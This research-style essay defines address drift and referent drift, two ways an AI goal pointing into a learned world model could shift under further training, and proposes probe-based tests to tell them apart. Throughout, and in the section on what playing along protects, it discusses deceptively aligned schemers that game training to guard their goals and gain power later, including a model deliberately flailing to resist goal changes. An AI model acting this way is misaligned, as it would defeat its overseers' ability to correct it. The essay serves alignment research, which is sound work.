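# Address drift and referent drift: two ways a goal that points into a learned world model can change

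## How a goal can point into a learned world model

Address drift and referent drift are two ways in which further training could change what an AI system aims for. Both assume that a neural network trained on enough data contains a world model, the part of it that represents how things are and what will happen. If the network also has a goal, the goal can refer to a concept already in the world model instead of containing its own description of what it aims at, much as a shopping list includes the word "milk" without a description of milk. As training continues, the world model changes. In address drift, the concept keeps its meaning but its representation moves inside the network, so the goal no longer points to it. In referent drift, the goal still points to the concept, but the concept has come to cover different things.

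"Address drift" and "referent drift" are not standard terms, and no body of work uses them. The arguments and evidence come from research mostly aimed at other questions: whether AI systems might deceive their trainers, how networks encode concepts, and how brains stay competent while their neurons change what they respond to. Applying these results to an AI system's goals is mostly inference.

### Activations, concept directions and read-outs

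A neural network consists of layers of simple units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. When a text or an image goes in, each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These lists are the network's activations. The weights change only during training, while the activations differ with every input. If a layer has 4,000 units, it produces a list of 4,000 numbers for each input, which one can treat as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

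Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a layer's activity. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula. Let h(x) be the layer's activity on input x and d be a direction, both written as lists of numbers. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. If d is the concept direction for some property, the total should steadily rise or steadily fall as the property becomes more present in x.

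One example is OthelloGPT, a small network of the language-model type that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers tried to recover the state of the board from the network's activity by fitting a direction for each square. They got 62 to 75% right when they looked for black and white stones, and 99% when they looked for "my stone" and "your stone". So the network did have a model of the board, but it distinguished stones by whose turn it was, and anyone looking for colours would have concluded that it barely represented the board. Other groups have found directions for the latitude and longitude of places in ordinary language models.

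A read-out is the set of weights that one part of a network uses to compute a value from another part's activity. In the simplest case, it does the same multiply-and-add, with its own list of weights w in place of d. The result tracks whatever feature's direction w lines up with, such as the direction for gold coins.

Probes are read-outs that researchers fit to a network's activity from outside, and the Othello directions were probes. Lee and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activity, but not whether the network uses it. Showing use requires an intervention. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic intervened when they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet, turned it up, and got output about the bridge. When a goal reads a concept, the network is using that information, so probe results are only indirect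 evidence about such goals.

Not every concept is represented as a straight line. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums along a spiral. Researchers found a linear form for the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the one between a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation makes sense only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and set of inputs. "Concept direction" is therefore a simplification that works for some concepts in some settings. A goal could in principle point to a circular representation, and the question of drift would still arise, but most of the available measurements assume lines.

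### What capability training consists of

Capability training is any training meant to make a model better at tasks. Every stage of training uses gradient descent, which works out what small change to each weight would improve a score, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

A language model's first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that other current methods are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. If that is right, most of the world model also forms during pretraining, and later stages work on a world model that is already there.

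Later training stages are still substantial. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes mid-training, a stage that typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of selected text, heavy on science, mathematics and code. It is meant more to instil habits that reinforcement learning can then amplify, such as checking work and backtracking, than to add knowledge. This preparation seems to matter a lot. The same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, a Chinese open model, but failed entirely on Meta's Llama, whose earlier training had contained less worked reasoning.

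In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and gradient descent makes the successful ones more likely. One run in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used 14 kinds of automatically checkable task, including tool use, programming and reasoning. At each of the run's 20 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts. The researchers kept only prompts on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They also left out a common penalty for straying from the starting model's behaviour. Commercial-scale runs combine many kinds of task. According to *PivotRL* (2026), Nvidia trained Nemotron-3-Super with one method on tasks in which the model acts through tools, and used other environments for reasoning and chat.

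How much all this changes a world model is an empirical question. Twenty small steps may hardly change it, and hundreds of billions of tokens could change it much more. World models are still improving from one generation to the next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares how well 13 of OpenAI's base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code, and finds that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Because this is a comparison between models, it doesn't show how much the concepts inside any one of them shift as its training continues, but it does make it seem unlikely that the world models of 2026 have reached a final form.

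### From a coin detector to a pointer

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the edited transcript of a talk, describes how a goal might come to refer to a world model. It starts from an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a gold coin in a simple video game. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin around in training fixes that mistake. Hubinger assumes training varied enough to eventually catch all such mistakes, so that only an agent that fully understands the intended target can score perfectly.

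Early on, the agent has many rough proxies for that target. One might be a poor gold-coin detector connected to the part of the network that chooses actions. Meanwhile, the agent is learning about its world, including what gold coins really are and, eventually, that a training process exists and what it rewards. Hubinger expects the agent's proxies and its knowledge of the world to improve together, because work on each brings diminishing returns, though knowledge of the world will tend to be ahead. On a hard task, something roughly correlated with the target is easy to find, but it is hard to understand the environment well enough to get it.

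This leaves what Hubinger calls an overhang, in which the world model represents the target better than the detector does, but the detector still steers the agent. The agent loses reward each time the detector responds to something that only looks like a coin. Gradient descent can remove this loss by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the better representation in the world model. When a listener asked whether such a drastic change could happen in small steps, Hubinger thought it could. A new circuit would start to feed the world model's understanding into the choice of actions and get more reward than the old proxies, which would gradually disappear.

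A pointer can still point at the wrong thing. Hubinger's example is a duckling whose rule is that the first thing it sees after hatching is its mother. If it sees a human first, it stays attached to that human however much it learns about ducks and mothers, because nothing it learns changes the rule. An AI system might likewise end up with a pointer to whatever a certain person says, or to whatever a certain computer has stored, and the two might be indistinguishable in ordinary training situations.

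In Hubinger's account, only the "corrigibly aligned" model, which cares about finding out what its trainers want and doing it, gets the pointer. In a deceptively aligned model, gradient descent keeps the old proxies and extends them into long-term goals, so an agent that cared about coins in the current game now cares about coins forever. This gives the agent a reason to play along in training so that it can collect coins later. Its goal comes from the crude detector, so treating a misaligned goal as a pointer goes beyond what Hubinger says in the talk.

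There are decent grounds for the extension. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) quotes a later comment in which Hubinger describes goals in general as pointers to things in the world model, "essentially always by necessity". Pointing to a concept also takes far less storage than building a second copy of it for the goal to use. Carlsmith estimates that a concept like honesty takes up at most about a million of a large model's trillion parameters, whereas singling out one concept among a quadrillion takes about 50 bits. These figures are rough, but any similar ones would support the same conclusion. Long-term goals also arguably need the world model. A detector that responds to gold pixels on a screen can't evaluate a plan about next year's coins, because the plan contains no pixels. To rank imagined futures by how many coins they contain, an agent has to take the count from its representation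 of those futures.

Carlsmith is unsure whether the contrast between a pointer and a "direct representation" of a goal is meaningful. His own goals seem to him to run through his concepts, and he can't say what the alternative would be. This is a fair objection to Hubinger's way of sorting models, but it doesn't affect the point here, because on Carlsmith's view too a goal depends on the concepts its owner thinks in. He also imagines a database in which "pleasure" is stored at location 15 and the goal directs the model to whatever is stored there, though he warns against relying on this image. Networks have no numbered slots, and the closest thing they have to a pointer is a read-out, a set of weights through which the goal takes its value from the world model's activity. This last step is an inference that neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith makes, and it assumes that the goal is a distinct enough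 part of the network to have its own weights.

### Scheming and goal-guarding

Whether a goal survives training matters most for a model that is trying to make it survive, which is the kind of model Carlsmith studies. A model engages in training-gaming when it understands its training process and deliberately tries to score well in it. Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. Some training-gamers might value a high score for itself, but a schemer wants one because it will help the schemer, or other AI systems, gain power later. Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce substantial scheming in a model somewhat above human level that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation.

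The usual explanation for why a high score would lead to power is that it protects the model's goal. Carlsmith repeats an example from earlier work by Hubinger and others, in which a robot wants to reach place B while its trainers reward it for going to place A. If the robot heads for B during training, gradient descent will alter it until it prefers A. So it goes to A during training, then to B once nobody can modify it.

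The robot is relying on what Carlsmith calls the goal-guarding hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, if a model aims at reward during training, it will end up with goals that it would want to see promoted, and if it doesn't, it will end up with goals that it would want promoted less. The model is in effect using its present goals to judge whether its successor deserves its help.

The strict form of the hypothesis, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, is that a model's goals basically stop changing once it starts training-gaming. The reasoning is that such a model already aims for reward, so training can only improve its skills. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because goals and skills may not be so cleanly separable. The loose form allows some change, as long as the goals change much less than they otherwise would have and the strategy is still worthwhile. This could be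 because the model is indifferent to the changes, or because it dislikes them but not enough to give up the strategy. A model that wants paperclips and expects to become one that wants blue paperclips loses something, since its successor will spend resources on paint, but it would still much rather empower that successor than a stranger. If it instead expects to end up wanting only high scores, goal-guarding has failed.

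Both forms assume that one can tell how much a goal has changed, which is harder when the goal is a pointer. Suppose training-gaming works perfectly, and gradient descent never changes the weights that connect the goal to the concept "gold coin". Training still changes the world model those weights point into, because capability training is largely meant to improve it. The direction that represents gold coins might rotate, or the concept might widen to include medals and casino chips. It is then unclear what it would mean for the goal to stay the same.

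## The two kinds of drift defined, with a worked example and a test

Suppose a goal takes its value from the world model through a single read-out with weights w. If h(x) is again a layer's activity on the input x, the goal's signal is

g(x) = w·h(x),

where the dot stands for multiply-and-add. If x describes a possible future and w reads the concept "gold coin", then g(x) measures how many gold coins that future contains, and an agent that cares about coins picks the future with the highest g. A real goal might combine many signals of this kind, but one is enough to define the terms.

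Training can change g in three ways. In address drift, h moves but the concept keeps its meaning, and w does not change to match. In referent drift, h comes to represent a different concept, which w still picks up. In read-out change, training alters w, perhaps so that the goal becomes "silver coin" instead.

Both kinds of drift change g for some inputs, so measuring g alone won't tell them apart. We can compare it with a second quantity, c(x), which is how strongly the rest of the network treats x as containing gold coins when it predicts, say, what a dealer would pay. At the start, g and c agree. After address drift, c sorts objects as it did before, but g no longer agrees with it. After referent drift, g and c still agree, but c sorts objects differently. Both can happen in one training run, in which case c has changed and g no longer agrees with it.

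Address drift resembles representational drift in neuroscience. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) defines this as cumulative changes, not fully explained by learning and behaviour, in what neurons respond to. The match is imperfect because capability training is a form of learning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that replaces its model of the world and whose original goal may not be well defined in the new one. Referent drift is a milder case of such an ontological crisis, because the goal still refers to something.

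### Only relative movement counts

A rotation turns the whole activation space without changing any length or angle. Write R for the matrix (a table of numbers) that carries out the rotation, and Rᵀ for the matrix that undoes it. If training turns every pattern of activity from h(x) to Rh(x), and also turns the read-out from w to Rw, the goal's signal becomes

(Rw)·(Rh(x)) = wᵀRᵀRh(x) = w·h(x),

because Rᵀ and R cancel. Both the activity and the weights have moved, yet the goal responds to every input exactly as before.

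The same cancellation works for a whole transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from, and adds to, a running total called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating this stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. According to *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), the only obstacle is the normalization step that rescales the activity before a layer reads it.

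That obstacle is minor. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the cancellation holds for transformers with a common kind of normalization, which divides each pattern of activity by its length. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so the network can rotate and normalize in either order with the same result. Another kind also subtracts an average and rescales each coordinate separately, but one can move those steps into the neighbouring weights beforehand. They used this to shrink large models by rotating the activity so that most of the variation fell on some of the coordinates, then deleting the others. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on test tasks.

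The distance a concept's direction has moved therefore isn't enough to tell whether the goal has changed. A concept's address also depends on the network it is in. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and finds that their activation spaces differ by what looks like a random rotation. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016 (1/√4,000), so a read-out moved from one such copy to another would pick up less than 2% of its concept's signal. Continued training of a single network starts from an existing arrangement, and there is no reason to expect it to scramble the directions this thoroughly.

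Address drift can also have the same effect on the goal as a change in the read-out. Because w·(Rh) equals (Rᵀw)·h, rotating all the activity h by 30 degrees while w stays fixed affects the goal in the same way as leaving the activity alone and rotating w by 30 degrees in the opposite direction. The two changes have different causes, though, and training-gaming might protect the goal's weights but not the activity they read.

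Rotations are a special case because they change the read-out w and the concept direction in the same way. If training stretches the coin direction to twice its length, w has to shrink by half to return the same value. A read-out and a concept direction are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are lists of 4,000 numbers. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about probes and shows what happens when researchers ignore it. Adding a probe's weights to the activity of the model Gemma-3-4B, to push it from "maintain" towards "maintains", also shifted probability to unrelated words such as "to". So w has to return the right value, but it need not point along the coin direction.

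A rotation has an effect only where it meets a part of the network that cannot rotate with the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives two examples: an output matrix that training leaves frozen, and the separate scaling factors that some normalization steps apply to each coordinate. By inference, a goal's read-out that training never adjusts would be another. Training may also rotate representations more freely in some directions than in others. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance, but in practice they do. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a popular form of gradient descent that scales its steps separately for each coordinate. This doesn't change the algebra, but it makes it harder to predict how a concept will move.

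The activity h can move a lot without changing the signal from a fixed read-out w. If training shifts h by s, the signal changes by w·s, which is zero whenever s is perpendicular to w. In a 4,000-dimensional space, h can therefore move in 3,999 independent directions without affecting the goal. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes the same idea in theories of the brain, where the harmless dimensions are called the "null coding space".

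### The gold coin after a 30-degree rotation

Before training, in a two-dimensional slice of activation space, the coin signal a lies along the first axis and another feature b, say shininess, lies along the second. The activity is h = (a, b), the read-out is w = (1, 0), and the goal's signal is g = a.

Now suppose training rotates the representation by 30 degrees. The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87 and the sine is 0.5, so the activity becomes

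(0.87a + 0.5b, −0.5a + 0.87b).

If w is still (1, 0), the goal's signal is now g = 0.87a + 0.5b, which is 0.87 of the coin signal plus 0.5 of the shininess. If w had turned too, it would be (0.87, −0.5), and multiplying this out gives g = a again.

Losing 13% of the coin signal does no harm in itself, because multiplying every value by 0.87 doesn't change how the agent ranks possible futures. The harm comes from the 0.5 weight on shininess. One gold coin now scores 0.87, while an object with no gold and a shininess of 2 scores 1. The agent will make shiny things instead of coins whenever producing a unit of shininess takes less than about 58% of the resources needed to make a coin (0.5 divided by 0.87). If the space had turned the other way, the weight would be negative, and the agent would give up coins to avoid shininess. In both cases, the world model still correctly represents which objects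 are coins.

Contamination also appears before much of the signal is lost. After a rotation of 10 degrees, the read-out keeps over 98% of the coin signal but already picks up 0.17 of the other feature. A measurement of how well the goal still responds to coins would show little change at that point. Any change in the agent's behaviour would depend on what the other feature is, how widely it varies, and how easily the agent can produce it. In a real network, many features could turn towards w at once, and the contamination would be a mixture of them.

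### A hundred objects and a refined concept

In this example of referent drift, the geometry stays fixed and the set of objects the concept covers changes. Of 100 objects, 60 are solid gold coins, 30 are gold-plated coins and 10 are neither. Early in training, the world model groups together everything that looks like a gold coin, so its concept covers 90 objects. Later it learns enough about metals to treat plated coins as something else, and the concept covers only the 60 solid ones. The read-out follows the concept perfectly throughout.

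The old and the refined concept agree on 70 of the 100 objects, since both include the 60 solid coins and exclude the 10 objects that are neither. They can still lead an agent to make very different coins. Suppose the agent makes coins as cheaply as it can, a plated coin costs a hundredth as much as a solid one, and the agent can afford ten solid coins. It makes 1,000 plated coins under the old concept and ten solid ones under the refined concept. None of the plated coins count as gold coins by the refined standard, and the ten solid coins are only 1% of the number it could have made by the old standard.

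The figure of 70 depends on which objects were in the collection. With 3 plated coins among the 100 instead of 30, the two concepts would agree on 97, and the agent would still switch from plated coins to solid ones. The game in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is the extreme case, because heading for the coin and heading for the edge of the screen were the same behavior as long as the coin was always at the edge. An agent that searches for the easiest way to satisfy a concept ends up at borderline cases, and those are the cases that refining the concept reclassifies. The share of ordinary cases on which two concepts agree is therefore a poor guide to how differently agents pursuing those concepts would act.

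### How linguists separate movement from meaning

In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) had to solve a version of this problem for words. They computed word vectors, lists of numbers that capture which words a word tends to appear near, separately for each decade from the early nineteenth century to the 1990s. Two of their three methods place the axes arbitrarily, so the vectors for "broadcast" in two decades could be far apart even if the word had not changed.

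They solved this by finding the single rotation that brings one decade's entire vocabulary as close as possible to the next decade's, applying it, and treating any remaining movement as change of meaning. Their second measure, the similarity between two words within the same decade, needs no alignment because rotation can't alter it. "Broadcast" moved away from "seed" and towards "radio", and "awful" moved from "majestic" towards "disgusting". On a set of 28 known shifts, their best method got the direction of change right every time when it used the largest English collection.

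Finding unknown shifts was harder. Hamilton and colleagues judged that seven of the ten words that moved most over the twentieth century, according to the best method, had really changed meaning. One of the other three was "romance", which had moved because the covers of some fiction books carried advertisements. So the movement that remains after alignment can have causes other than a change in meaning. The method also needs a large vocabulary, most of it stable, to work out the rotation. With only one word, it would be impossible to tell how much of the movement was rotation.

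Researchers studying an AI system should compare how its concepts relate to one another before and after training, as well as where each one lies. If "gold coin" has moved closer to "bullion" and further from "costume jewellery", a rotation can't explain the change. A linguist can repair a mismatch from outside by rotating one decade's word vectors onto another's, but a goal's read-out benefits only if something inside the network makes the equivalent adjustment.

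### A test with frozen and refitted read-outs

A simpler test uses two probes. Before the training in question, researchers label a set of objects, record the network's activity on each, and fit a probe that predicts the labels from that activity. After training, they record the activity on the same objects again, apply the original probe unchanged, and fit a new one to the later activity using the old labels. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, call the original the frozen probe and the new one the refit probe.

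*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) gives a simple example of why the comparison is worth making. If the order of the features feeding a network's final classifier is shuffled while the classifier stays fixed, its accuracy collapses, and by the usual measure the network has forgotten everything. But the features still contain all the information, and a new classifier would recover it. The paper therefore measures forgetting as the drop in accuracy from the best linear read-out of the old activity to the best linear read-out of the new activity. In this report's terms, the shuffled network is a case of pure address drift, because the frozen read-out fails and a refitted one succeeds.

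Refitting a read-out can recover lost accuracy after referent drift as well as after address drift. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that retrained probes recovered most of the accuracy that frozen ones had lost. Address drift, in which the information has moved, is the natural explanation for this result but not the only possible one. In the gold coin example, after the concept narrows to solid gold, a read-out that still follows it perfectly disagrees with the old labels on all 30 plated coins and matches them on the other 70 objects. If the network still represents plating as a separate feature, a refitted read-out can add the signal for "solid gold coin" to the signal for "plated coin" and match all 100 labels.

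So the test needs a second step, which checks how the model's own concept now sorts borderline cases. For example, researchers could check whether the model predicts that a dealer would pay the price of gold for a plated coin, and whether it predicts that the coin would weigh as much as a solid one of the same size. They would need to run the same checks before and after training, because a model could contain information about plating all along and still group the two kinds of coin together for most purposes. The table gives the expected results for the simple cases.

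| What happened in training | Frozen read-out, scored on old labels | Refitted read-out, scored on old labels | The model's own sorting of plated coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address drift | Gets worse | Recovers | Same as before |
| Referent drift | Gets 70 of 100 right | Recovers if the model still represents plating | Now excludes them |
| Loss of information | Gets worse | Stays worse | May become inconsistent |

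The pattern of errors also helps distinguish the two kinds of drift. After referent drift, the frozen read-out's errors all fall on plated coins. After address drift, they fall on inputs with whatever feature has turned towards the read-out, which may have nothing to do with borderline cases of the concept. The pattern is not decisive, because plated coins might happen to share that feature.

Finding the model's own concept is the hardest step. Asking a language model whether a plated coin is a gold coin tests how it uses the words, and it may use them as the questioner would even if its own concept differs. A training-gaming model might also choose its answer to influence its training. Its predictions about the coin's weight and price are harder to fake without losing accuracy at the task, though they show the concept only indirectly.

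### What the test cannot show

With 100 objects and 4,000 dimensions, a linear read-out, or probe, can almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new objects is informative. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how language models represent spans of time, describes some useful controls. One fits the probe to shuffled labels, and another replaces the probe's direction with a random one. In that study both did no better than chance, as they should if the original probe had found something real. A third restricts the probe to a few dimensions. Most of the signal survived this restriction, which suggests that the information was compact and not scattered across the whole space. In the gold coin example, the probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline of 90%, because 90 of the 100 objects carry the old label "coin" and a probe that always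 answers "coin" would get those right.

Even a well-behaved probe may give an ambiguous result. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked both types of probe while a model underwent reinforcement learning on code, and both lost accuracy, the frozen one about twice as much. They point out that the gap between the two shows that the old probe fits the network less well, but not how much of the change is rotation and how much is loss of information. Some of the apparent loss may also be information that is still present in a form no linear read-out can recover.

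A deeper problem is that a refitted read-out can reconstruct a category that the model no longer uses. A probe can compute the sum of "solid" and "plated" even if nothing else in the network does. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) show that a network may not use information that a probe can read. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), in which the network has to close each bracket in the right order. Probes could read from the activity how deeply nested each position was, but on the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions that carried this information did not lower accuracy. The network depended on a single attention link, from each closing bracket back to the last bracket still open. Cutting that link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage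 points, whereas cutting a random link lowered it by about one.

Further interventions suggested that the attention mechanism does use the depth information to find the right bracket, so deleting a direction in one place can miss its use somewhere else. These networks had only two layers, and Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger ones behave the same way. But the general point applies to concepts too. Finding the old, broad category of gold coins with a probe after training does not show that the model still uses it.

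The opposite mistake is to conclude that the goal's read-out has lost its target because an agent stops pursuing coins while a probe still finds coins in its activity. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example of why this doesn't follow. Let the right answer Z be either 0 or 1, and suppose a model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always lower, so the model always answers 0, even when a probe on its activity finds that the answer is 1. But the second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the information has reached the final stage intact, and the fault lies in how the model compares the scores. An agent's read-out could likewise work properly while a later step fails.

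The probe is also only a stand-in for the goal's own read-out. A frozen probe goes stale because nobody updates it, whereas gradient descent can update the weights inside a network whenever errors there reduce reward. The test measures how inaccurate a read-out would become if nothing updated it, but it can't show whether training keeps the goal's read-out up to date.

Only an intervention can settle which signals the goal depends on. In the rotated example, researchers could raise the coin signal a by one unit while holding shininess fixed. The model's predictions would change as if there were one more coin, and the goal's signal would rise by 0.87. They could then raise shininess by one unit while holding the coin signal fixed. The predictions about coins would stay the same, but the goal's signal would rise by 0.5, and the agent would start to prefer the shinier future. A preference that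 changes without a change in the matching belief is evidence that the goal no longer matches the concept. After pure referent drift, the two would still change together. Turning a solid coin into a plated one would lower the model's count of gold coins and the agent's interest equally.

Interventions can create effects that the network would not otherwise show. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave the language model Pythia-1.4B lists of paired items and asked it to recall the pairings. At the end of pretraining, pushing the model's activity towards the probe's answer corrected about two thirds of its errors, compared with 8% for an equally strong push in a wrong direction. They still do not conclude that the unmodified model uses that direction. Goals are harder to test this way, because the experimenter must tell an agent's preferences apart from its beliefs, and the preferences must pass through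 a read-out distinct enough to test.

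## The case that the representation moves and the goal's read-out is left behind

The case for address drift starts from the argument for crystallization, which seems to show the opposite. If a schemer keeps training from changing its goal's read-out, training also won't repair the read-out when the world model changes.

### Why training would leave the goal alone

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that once a model's crude proxies have become long-term goals, their content stops affecting its performance. Models whose goals are to get gold coins, stamps or paperclips all do what the trainers reward, so that they can pursue those goals later. Changing one goal into another would not improve performance, so Hubinger says no updates affect what the goal is "except for regularization updates".

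Regularization acts on the weights regardless of how they affect reward. The most common kind, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With typical settings (a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1), each step removes one part in 100,000, so after 100,000 steps a read-out that nothing else acts on keeps about 37% of its length. Its direction stays the same because all its entries shrink by the same factor. Weight decay therefore weakens the goal relative to the agent's other motives without changing the goal's object.

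Weight decay can have large effects when other pressures are weak. Hubinger discusses an experiment in which a network trained on an arithmetic task for a very long time before it converged on the exact method. A listener reported that this convergence doesn't happen with weight decay turned off, and Hubinger suggested that without it there may be too little gradient in that period to change the network. A schemer's goal would also be in a part of the network where pressures other than weight decay are weak.

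### The update rule for an idle read-out

Gradient descent lowers a quantity called the loss, written L, which falls as predictions or rewards improve. For a goal with the signal g(x) = w·h(x), the step that gradient descent takes on w after seeing the input x is

Δw = −η (∂L/∂g) h(x).

Here η is the learning rate, and ∂L/∂g is how much the loss would change if the goal's signal g changed slightly. The correction is proportional to ∂L/∂g, so if ∂L/∂g is zero, w does not change, which is Hubinger's conclusion.

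Training can still change the activity h, because the weights that produce it also serve everything else the model does. Any shift in h that isn't perpendicular to w changes the goal's signal, and later training steps don't correct the change because the signal has no effect on the loss. A read-out whose signal has no effect on the loss is called an idle read-out. Hubinger doesn't draw this second consequence, but it follows from the same zero gradient.

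By contrast, training corrects a read-out that is in use, such as one that predicts how many gold coins a dealer will find in a box. Suppose that training rotates the representation by 30 degrees, as in the earlier example, and that the next box contains one unit of shininess and no coins. The activity is now (0.5, 0.87), so the old weights (1, 0) return 0.5 instead of 0. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes the weights to about (0.975, −0.044), and the next prediction for the same box is 0.45. Each further step on this box removes a tenth of the remaining error. With enough boxes of different kinds, the weights approach the correct new address, (0.87, −0.5). The goal's read-out started with the same weights and receives the same inputs, but its error is not part of the loss, so its weights are still (1, 0) after a million steps.

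Real training differs from this rule in two ways. One is momentum, which adds to each step a fading total of earlier gradients. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained three small language models to classify the sentiment of texts and then the topics of news stories. In all 18 runs, the models assigned less and less probability to the old sentiment answers as a group, but in 16 they got better at telling the right one from the wrong one. Some ended up never giving the right answer as their top choice, although they still ranked it above the other old answer 63 to 81% of the time. Much of the fall in probability came from stored gradients, which lowered it even when the current gradient would have raised it. So a model can keep a distinction but lose the link between that distinction and its behaviour. For an idle read-out, though, momentum matters only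 briefly, because with the usual setting of 0.9, less than a tenth of a stored gradient remains after 22 steps.

Adam complicates the argument further, because it divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. If one weight's gradient is a thousand times smaller than those of its neighbours but consistent in direction, its steps will still be about the same size as theirs. The argument therefore needs the effect on reward to be zero, or so erratic that the steps cancel out, and not just very small.

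### What playing along protects

Changes to the goal's read-out, w, must affect reward in some cases, because the model cooperates with training for the sake of that goal. If w shrank to zero, the model would have no future outcome to wait for and no motive to score well, and gradient descent would have something to correct. The argument therefore depends on which errors in w would reduce reward.

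Suppose the agent compares two imagined futures. In the first, it plays along now and gains power later. In the second, it defects now and its trainers catch it. Let D be the goal's signal in the first future minus its signal in the second, and let the agent play along with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)). If D is 10, it plays along 99.995% of the time. A small increase in D would then raise this probability by only 0.000045 times that increase, so the corrections to w are small, though Adam could enlarge them if they are consistent.

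These corrections make the agent place more value on whatever future follows from playing along, whether or not that future contains gold coins. What that future contains depends on what the agent would do with its power. An agent whose read-out has picked up shininess would use its power to make shiny things, so it imagines a future full of them. In the 30-degree example, a correction on such a future increases the weight on shininess and leaves the weight on coins unchanged. In this simple model, training protects the agent's having some long-term goal strong enough to make waiting worthwhile, but it doesn't protect this particular goal and may even entrench the error.

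Training would correct some errors. If the training environment contains shiny objects, an agent that has come to value them may stop to collect them and lose reward. Training then acts against either the contamination or the agent's impatience to collect them. This keeps the goal free of things that tempt the agent during training, but many possible contaminants aren't present then.

A model could also try to make its reward depend on its goal's content. Carlsmith considers a model that adopts a policy of checking whether it still wants paperclips and flailing uselessly if it doesn't. Changing the goal would then reduce reward, so gradient descent would avoid it. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard, because the check has to respond to tiny changes and gradient descent might just delete it. Address drift makes it harder still, because a check that relied on the goal's own read-out would detect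 no change. The model would have to compare the goal's signal with its concept of a paperclip without using that read-out to find the concept.

This argument assumes that the goal is separate from the skills that training improves. Carlsmith, who doubts this, imagines an altruist who stacks bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to stack better. The altruist might well end up loving good brickwork. Hubinger also expects real cases to be "a complex mess". If goals and skills are tangled in this way, part of the goal is used during training and does get updated. But those updates improve brick-stacking, so they would keep the read-out aimed at charity only where charity helped with stacking. Tangling therefore weakens the claim that the read-out is idle, but it gives no reason to expect the read-out to stay on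 target.

### Floating from paperclips to staples

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, told Carlsmith about a related problem. If a very wide range of long-term goals would motivate a model equally well to play along in training, nothing seems to stop gradient descent from changing its goal from paperclips to staples, since the model would score highly with either. Carlsmith says the content of the goal is free to "float around" as long as the goal still motivates scheming.

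Grace describes read-out change, not address drift. The paperclip concept stays where it was, but w now reads the neighbouring concept. We could tell the two kinds of change apart with a frozen copy of the original w, which would still respond to paperclips after read-out change but would respond to a mixture of paperclips and something else after address drift.

Both possibilities follow from the fact that reward doesn't depend on the goal's content. For the goal to float to staples, something has to push the read-out w towards staples. Carlsmith mentions regularization, but plain weight decay only shrinks w. Address drift requires no push on w, only that the representation h keeps moving, as it would if capability training reorganizes the world model. If the content really is irrelevant to reward, address drift is therefore easier to explain.

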